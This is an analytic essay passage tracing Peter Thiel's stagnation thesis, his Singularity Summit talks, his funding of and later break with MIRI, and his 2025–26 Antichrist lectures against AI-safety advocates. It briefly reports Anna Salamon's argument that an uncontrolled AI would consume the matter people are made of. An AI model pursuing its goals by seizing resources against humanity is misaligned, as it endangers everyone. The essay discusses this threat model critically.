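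That looks exaggerated. Ignoring taxes and children, someone who starts work at 20, dies at 85, earns no return on savings after inflation and wants to spend the same amount every year could retire at 59 by saving 40 percent of their income. Retiring at 80 would require saving only about 8 percent. Stagnation could push people towards saving 40 percent or working until 80, but they would need to do both only if their savings lost value or they lived to about 120.

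Thiel's stronger reason for fearing stagnation was political. Notaro reported him as saying that capitalism in crisis turns into totalitarianism rather than freedom. The 1930s partly support this, since the Depression helped bring the Nazis to power. But Britain and the United States stayed democratic through the same slump, so a crisis makes tyranny more likely without making it the usual result.

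### The danger of going fast

Thiel's list treated killer robots and a slow Singularity as separate worries, but reducing one risk may increase the other. If designing a safe AI takes longer than designing a powerful one, hastening the Singularity leaves less time for safety work. Thiel said that stability depended on a *good* Singularity, but the reports of his talk do not explain how to get one.

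In the institute's opening talk the day before, its researcher Anna Salamon argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which smart machines build still smarter ones, would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save everything people care about. According to Bryan Bishop's rough notes on the talk, she said that most goals an AI might have would be easier to reach by using the matter that people and their surroundings are made of. She did not think anyone could steer the process once it had begun, and compared trying to do so to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. She concluded that people would have to choose the right kind of AI before they started it.

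Extinction is also the larger danger because it is permanent, whereas a country can recover from default or stagnation. Investors may be able to ignore the chance of ruin, as Thiel had argued in 2007, but a society deciding how fast to develop AI has to take it into account.

One of Schulman's readers offered a better argument for speed, which compares one catastrophe with another. Meteors and pandemics threaten people whether or not technology advances, and a smarter civilisation could deal with them more easily. But a meteor large enough to end civilisation is extremely unlikely in any given decade, so that danger would justify only a very small extra risk from AI. Pandemics are a more serious consideration, although most defences against them don't require a superhuman machine.

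### Questions from the audience

A little over halfway through the talk, more people had lined up to ask questions than for any earlier speaker, including Ray Kurzweil, the Summit's main attraction.

The first question was about the recession, and Thiel predicted no more bubbles for 20 years. He said the economy would either boom continuously or stay bust, because people had become too aware of the cycle for it to go on. Two years earlier he had forecast repeated booms and busts over the next ten or twenty years. By January 2010 he had changed his view again, telling Wired that the markets were "back to a zone of irrational exuberance", perhaps a more irrational one than before the internet crash, because this time there was "no story about the future".

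Khan (2010), in *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition*, noticed the conflict and wondered whether he had misremembered the Summit, but Schulman had written down the same prediction while Thiel was speaking. Thiel may have changed his mind because share prices had since risen sharply, while his hedge fund, Clarium, had bet against them. Clarium lost 25 percent in 2009 and 23 percent in 2010, according to Stanford Law School's *Life After Facebook*, a profile that praises his forecasts but blames his timing. The cryptocurrency boom and crash of 2021 and 2022 later showed that new bubbles can form even when people are aware of past ones.

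When asked whether government should pay for innovation, Thiel said that the government was nowhere near focused enough on science and technology, and that it had no role to play. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless he meant that the government of the day could not do the job. In an interview that Reason published in 2008, he had said that markets underpay for work that benefits all of humanity, which is the usual argument for public funding. The internet, his best example of recent progress, began as a US Defense Department project.

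Another questioner brought up *Our Posthuman Future*, in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama warns that enhancing some people would divide humanity into superhumans and the rest. Thiel called this a non-argument and called Fukuyama hysterical, and the audience applauded enthusiastically. He said that technology filters down, as mobile phones had. When someone asked what would happen if only the rich got the new technologies, he replied that he was more worried that nobody would get them. Notaro, who was sympathetic to the talk, doubted that this was a proper answer.

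Phones spread because their makers earn more by selling to billions of people than to a few. The same may be true of many medical treatments, but it is less likely to be true of an advantage that is valuable because others lack it, such as control of the most powerful AI. Thiel said in 2007 that after a good Singularity one company might be worth more than everything else put together, and such a company would not have to share much.

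Schulman then joined the queue and asked what happens when growth reaches its limits. Thiel said that there might be another collapse like that of the past two years, and that people would have to deal with it then. Schulman pressed him, but the audience grew restless and Thiel more or less repeated himself. Afterwards Schulman thought he should have asked why people should hurry to innovate if collapse is coming anyway, now or later.

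Thiel could have answered that a later collapse is better, because an economy that grows to 2.43 times its size and then loses a third of its income is still about 1.6 times as rich as when it started. But he would then have had to give up the claim that growth brings stability. If people always borrow in proportion to the growth they expect, faster growth increases their debts along with their incomes, and the next disappointment can be just as severe.

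Schulman nevertheless called Thiel an engaging speaker with a fascinating thesis, and in November The New Atlantis listed the video among the three best of the Summit. In a closing post, which *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) reproduces, Schulman called the event as a whole rather conventional, with dry talks and slides in quick succession. Khan summed up Thiel's talk as "Overall a pessimistic view".

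### The two panels

Immediately afterward, Thiel joined David Rose and Mark Gorenberg on a panel of venture capitalists. He said he liked companies that expected to lose money for a long time, because investors tended to undervalue them. His example was FedEx, whose first five or six investors lost money while the seventh made a lot. This is an odd example, because it suggests that investors should wait for others to invest first.

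The moderator asked Thiel and the other panellists how the Singularity affected their decisions. One panellist said they were all optimistic about technology, but that he didn't look more than about ten years ahead. Thiel thought the Singularity made some difference, and that it was a good time to invest in biotechnology. Then a man in the audience asked, with some annoyance, why nobody had mentioned investing in AI. Thiel did not seem enthusiastic, according to The New Atlantis. Less than a year later he met the founders of DeepMind and agreed to back them.

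Later that afternoon Thiel joined Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who researched ways to stop ageing, for a discussion about changing the world. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, moderated and asked when each of them had first wanted to do so. Thiel said that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age, and that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Schulman's account in The New Atlantis doesn't include any argument between Thiel and Yudkowsky about whether hurrying towards the Singularity would make it more dangerous.

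Vassar also asked what they would work on if the Singularity were not an issue. Yudkowsky chose human rationality, and de Grey chose threats to humanity's survival other than ageing. Thiel said he would study competition, which can be extremely good but can also crush people. He had played chess seriously when he was young, and he was glad that computers had overtaken people at it, because this made him see that he shouldn't put himself under so much strain over the game.

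The only clear disagreement was about persuasion. De Grey wanted to embarrass people who defend ageing, so that they would see how wrong they were. Thiel thought this was a bad approach, because people start from different cultures and values and may have deep reasons for their beliefs. He preferred to explain his case to them. Khan thought Thiel seemed "a little out of place" on the panel, while Schulman found him easily the most charming person on the stage.

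## What became of the stagnation argument, and of Thiel's view of the people he had funded?

After 2009 Thiel continued to argue that technology outside computing had stalled, and he came to see AI as almost the only exception. As the Singularity Institute grew more pessimistic about AI, he decided that the people he had funded wanted to stop the one technology still advancing. In 2025 he named Yudkowsky in a series of lectures on the Antichrist.

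### "Back to the Future"

Thiel's last Summit talk, in New York in October 2011, divided progress into two kinds, an idea he later explained in the interview series Conversations with Bill Kristol. He draws globalisation on a horizontal axis, because it means copying things that work, and technology on a vertical axis, because it means doing something new. The engineers who built the first railway made vertical progress, and the countries that then copied it made horizontal progress.

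Thiel argued that horizontal progress alone would end in conflict over resources. The average American used about 22 barrels of oil in 2011, so if everyone had copied American habits with that year's technology, the world would have needed nearly five times as much oil. Thiel has since described a world without growth as "a zero sum nasty Malthusian society", where government turns autocratic. The remark appears in *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his views written for followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

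The argument leaves out the new technology that shortages can bring about, though it does not rest on debts, as his 2009 talk did. High oil prices made it worthwhile for American drillers to break open shale rock, and the price then fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $50 the next year. Thiel admitted in 2015 that the size of the fall had surprised him. He also doubted that shale drilling would be profitable at the lower price, but American oil output later reached record levels.

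Thiel looked to founders rather than government to end the stagnation. He said in 2015 that if Einstein wrote to the White House today, the mail room would lose his letter, and he put more hope in companies such as Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla. Yet the past achievements he missed most, such as the Apollo programme, were government projects. The Belfer Center's *Pessimistic Billionaire*, an admiring account of his view of economic history, reports that he credited the booms of the 1940s to 1960s to innovation "accelerated by government". SpaceX itself relied on NASA contracts to grow. Thiel's view makes sense only if government has since lost its ability to accelerate innovation, which he believes it has.

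Steve Jobs had died ten days before the conference, and Thiel criticised people's awe of him and Apple. According to the New Yorker profile *No Death, No Taxes*, Thiel was enthralled by technology but thought people dazzled by gadgets had forgotten how much larger technological change could be. He also thought successful people missed the stagnation because their own lives had kept improving. In his account, someone born in 1950 into the richest tenth of Americans had seen life improve for 61 years, but most Americans of that age had not.

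The economist Tyler Cowen spoke at the same Summit on "The Great Stagnation", the title of his recent book. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, showed charts of how much human life had improved. Both views can be true, because life can keep getting better while the rate of improvement falls.

### "The End of the Future"

That month National Review published "The End of the Future", an essay in which Thiel went through the evidence field by field, comparing progress with what people had expected in the 1950s and 1960s.

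| Field | Thiel's evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Top speeds rose for centuries, then fell when Concorde retired in 2003 | Few people ever flew on Concorde, and ordinary flights became much cheaper |
| Energy | Oil prices quadrupled in 1973, and costly energy roughly cancelled out the gains from computers | Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and again in 2014 |
| Farming | Grain yields rose 126 percent from 1950 to 1980, but only 47 percent in the three decades after | The second rise began from a much higher base |
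| Medicine | American men's life expectancy rose 4.7 years from 1970 to 1990, but 3.8 years from 1990 to 2010 | A gain of 3.8 years is still large |
| Computing | Fast progress, and "the single great hope for the technological future" | – |

The size of the farming slowdown depends on how it is measured. If a field yielded 100 sacks of grain in 1950, it yielded 226 in 1980 and about 332 by 2011. The yearly growth rate fell by more than half, from about 2.8 percent to 1.3 percent. But the gain in sacks fell by only about a sixth, from 126 in the first period to 106 in the second.

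Thiel admitted that progress as a whole is hard to measure. He wrote that nobody can master nanotechnology, cryptography, superstring theory and "610 other disciplines" well enough to compare them. He returned to this at COSM, a technology conference, when discussing George Gilder's *Life After Google*. According to the transcript in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he agreed with Gilder that computing would become less centralised, but complained that people discuss the speed of progress only vaguely, while scientists can measure the constants of physics to many decimal places.

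If nobody can add up progress across fields, neither Thiel nor critics of the stagnation thesis can show whether overall progress is fast or slow. Thiel relied on wages to show that it was slow, but they are as weak a guide to technology here as they were in his 2009 talk. His case is stronger for particular fields, such as supersonic flight and nuclear power, than for technology as a whole.

### Easy gains or too many rules?

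In his book, Cowen mostly blames the end of easy gains. America had already used up its free land, sent most of its bright children to school, and exploited inventions such as electricity and the car. Thiel puts more weight on regulation and culture. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in 2015, he told Cowen that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". He said that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug past the US Food and Drug Administration cost about $1 billion. Failure in a field then discourages the next generation from entering it, and he thought no sane parent would tell a child to study nuclear engineering.

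Thiel and Cowen differ mainly in emphasis. Thiel calls the causes of stagnation "overdetermined", meaning there are more than enough of them, and in 2024 he listed the exhaustion of easy ideas as one possibility. In 2015, Cowen asked him whether Americans had lost the will to attempt another Apollo.

If regulation were the main cause, countries with lighter rules should have pulled ahead, but growth slowed across the rich world after 1973. Thiel replies that American regulators in effect set the rules everywhere. Nobody would trust Argentina's regulators to approve a new type of reactor, he says, so a company can't escape American rules by building it there. That is plausible for reactors and medicines, but much less so for farming. The drug example also overstates the cost of rules. Much of that $1 billion is spent on drugs that fail in trials on patients, which a company would need to run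 even if no regulator asked for them.

Thiel gave a darker explanation in an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes in part. He thinks India's first atomic test, in 1974, did more to stall nuclear power than the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The test showed how easily a country could turn civilian reactor technology into weapons, and governments responded with rules that made new plants too expensive. He suspects that fear of destruction also slowed science more widely, and said that if every field had kept accelerating, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here".

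In 2007 Thiel answered Bill Joy with a call to accelerate. By 2024 he had conceded that slowing down might have saved the world, though he thought the slowdown had "deeply deranged our society".

### AI as a distant prospect

Thiel made vertical progress the central idea of *Zero to One* (2014), a business book based on his Stanford class on start-ups. *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford*, a forum post about the class, describes him as an investor in Vicarious, a company trying to build AGI. At a talk on the book, someone asked whether he feared AI as much as Musk did. He said its arrival would be "like aliens landing on this planet", and was more a political question than an economic one. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, which reproduces the exchange, concludes that he took the danger seriously but worried less than Musk because he thought AGI was very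 distant.

In March 2015 Thiel gave a lecture at Harvard, again called "Back to the Future". The abstract, published by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, lists AI replacing humanity among "very long term nightmares" that distract people from the next twenty years. When Cowen asked him that year what would end the stagnation, Thiel called AI "slightly overhyped" and suggested self-driving cars.

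Cowen also asked which statistic would show that the stagnation was over. Thiel rejected the question because he thought the answer depended on what people chose to do. He had the same objection to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, because he thought the book's accelerating charts encouraged people to "sit back, eat popcorn" and watch the future arrive. This explains why he funded the research despite doubting the charts, but it also leaves the stagnation thesis without a clear test. He did offer one on another occasion, when he said that if machines were really replacing workers, the productivity figures would show it.

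Thiel's funding of MIRI ended in 2015. In December of that year, he and other backers pledged money to OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory that aimed to build AGI safely.

### "From transhumanism to Luddite"

Thiel has publicly explained his disappointment with MIRI at least twice. He first did so in a speech on November 4, 2022, listed on the programme of Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022) as "The End of the Future". He repeated much of it at the Oxford Union in January 2023. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the Oxford passage.

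Thiel said that the Singularity Institute had been "accelerationist" and utopian, wanting faster progress and thinking that people needed only "to be a little bit careful". He said that by 2015 it no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard and had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp". In his view, it had gone from transhumanism, the belief in using technology to overcome human limits, to something "Luddite". He took Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", as confirmation. Yudkowsky wrote there that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people want it to have, and should aim to die "with slightly more dignity".

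Thiel is right that the institute once meant to build the technology, as its tax filings stated, but wrong to treat its fear of AI as a later development. In 2008, Yudkowsky published a chapter on AI as a risk to human survival. Anna Salamon's opening talk at the 2009 Summit, where Thiel also spoke, was about the same danger. By February 2011, the staff were warning GiveWell against spreading knowledge of how to build AGI.

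The institute had therefore always treated safety as a condition of building AGI, while Thiel remembers it as a small precaution. The institute's estimate of the odds changed most. Thiel also gave more money after MIRI made its most visible change of direction, to mathematical research on safety, by matching donations in the winter of 2013–14.

The "dignity" post, which appeared on April Fools' Day, is less resigned than Thiel made it sound. At Stanford he compared it to handing out poisoned Kool-Aid, as the People's Temple cult did in 1978. Yudkowsky measured dignity by how much an action improves humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts as much as raising it from one in a hundred to about two in a hundred. He told readers to keep working on the problem without pretending that success was likely, and warned them against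 desperate acts.

The forum post *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* recommends the speech with caveats and points out that Thiel offered no direct argument against the case that AI is dangerous. At Stanford he had conceded the hardest part of that case, saying that with a superhuman AGI "you will never know that it's aligned". Anyone who accepts this has a good reason to be as worried as Yudkowsky.

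The forum post also complains that Thiel badly misquoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". At Stanford, Thiel had presented restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, preventive policing and global governance as four things Bostrom said the world must do. Bostrom lists them as possible ways to stabilise a world in which some new invention makes mass destruction easy.

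### The Antichrist lectures

Thiel objects mainly to the proposed remedy, global control of the computing power used for AI, which he told Rogan "sounds even worse" than the danger it is meant to prevent. He also thought that the people warning about AI were winning the argument, and that governments would regulate AI heavily once it began to affect the physical world. He believed computers had escaped heavy regulation because most of what happened on them did not affect the physical world.

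He gave this fear a religious form in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. He said an earlier age would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist. According to recordings quoted by SpaceDaily, he described the modern one as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and said, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, Reason reports, he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* noted that he had once funded Yudkowsky.

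*EA as Antichrist* also restates the argument without the theology. In this version, would-be tyrants often win power by promising protection from some great threat. People who exaggerate the threat from AI give such tyrants an excuse, and the resulting rules would stop the only technology likely to bring growth soon. Without growth, people fight over what already exists, so it is better to accept more risk from AI.

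Thiel is right that governments use emergencies to expand their authority, and since 2023 Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on the largest AI training runs, backed by force if necessary. But Yudkowsky does not want to stop all science, and countries have agreed to ban chemical weapons without forming a world government. Much also depends on how large the threat is. In June 2025, Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. His rough guess was that it mattered about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, which might not be enough to end the stagnation.

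That estimate weakens his own case. If AI is only as important as the early internet, slowing it would cut growth somewhat but would hardly decide whether civilisation stagnates. If it is powerful enough to end the stagnation, it could also cause the disasters that Yudkowsky fears. Thiel replies that even without AI-driven growth, a static society is the greater danger. But the tyranny and poverty that such a society might bring can end, unlike extinction.

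Yudkowsky answered the lectures with a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*. He said that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with conventional Christian belief. Thiel takes "peace and safety", from the first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan, but *EA as Antichrist* points out that the phrase is usually read as describing people who feel secure just before disaster strikes. On that reading, the verse fits those who say that AI is safe better than those who warn about it.

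Thiel widened the attack in 2026, repeating the lectures in Rome in March and writing a second essay on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objected that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith once its supporters are called servants of the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but the second objection is serious because the label condemns a rule regardless of its merits.

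In Aspen on June 30, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of unintentionally serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). In October he told a private audience in Nashville that the pope and Barack Obama were exploiting AI's unpopularity, and he described regulation as a step towards a "one world government" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). He also still fears catastrophe. The headline of Buchanan (2026), *Vance's Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are 'Sleepwalking Into Armageddon'*, quotes a warning he gave that month.

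### Has AI ended the stagnation?

Thiel doubted in 2025 that more intelligence would help much, because the world already had plenty of smart people and "things have been stuck for other reasons". In mathematics this has turned out to be wrong. In 2026 AI solved some of the field's most famous open problems, which had remained open because they were too hard for people to solve alone, not because regulators had held mathematicians back.

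But mathematics needs no factory, clinical trial or building permit, so it is the kind of work the stagnation thesis always excluded. The results are weaker in fields that rely less on pure thought. Studies from the same year found that AI increased work in progress much more than finished output, and that physical testing was becoming a bottleneck. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because even in software, Thiel's own example of a lightly regulated industry, people still have to review code and decide what is worth building.

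The bottleneck in physical testing fits Thiel's claim that the world of atoms moves more slowly than the world of bits, but it gives less support to his view that regulation is the cause. Cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover, whatever the rules. Deregulation could shorten the wait for approval, but faster experiments would need more laboratories and better equipment, some of which AI may help design. Productivity figures, the test Thiel once proposed, may also lag behind the technology. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and most of the gains came afterwards.
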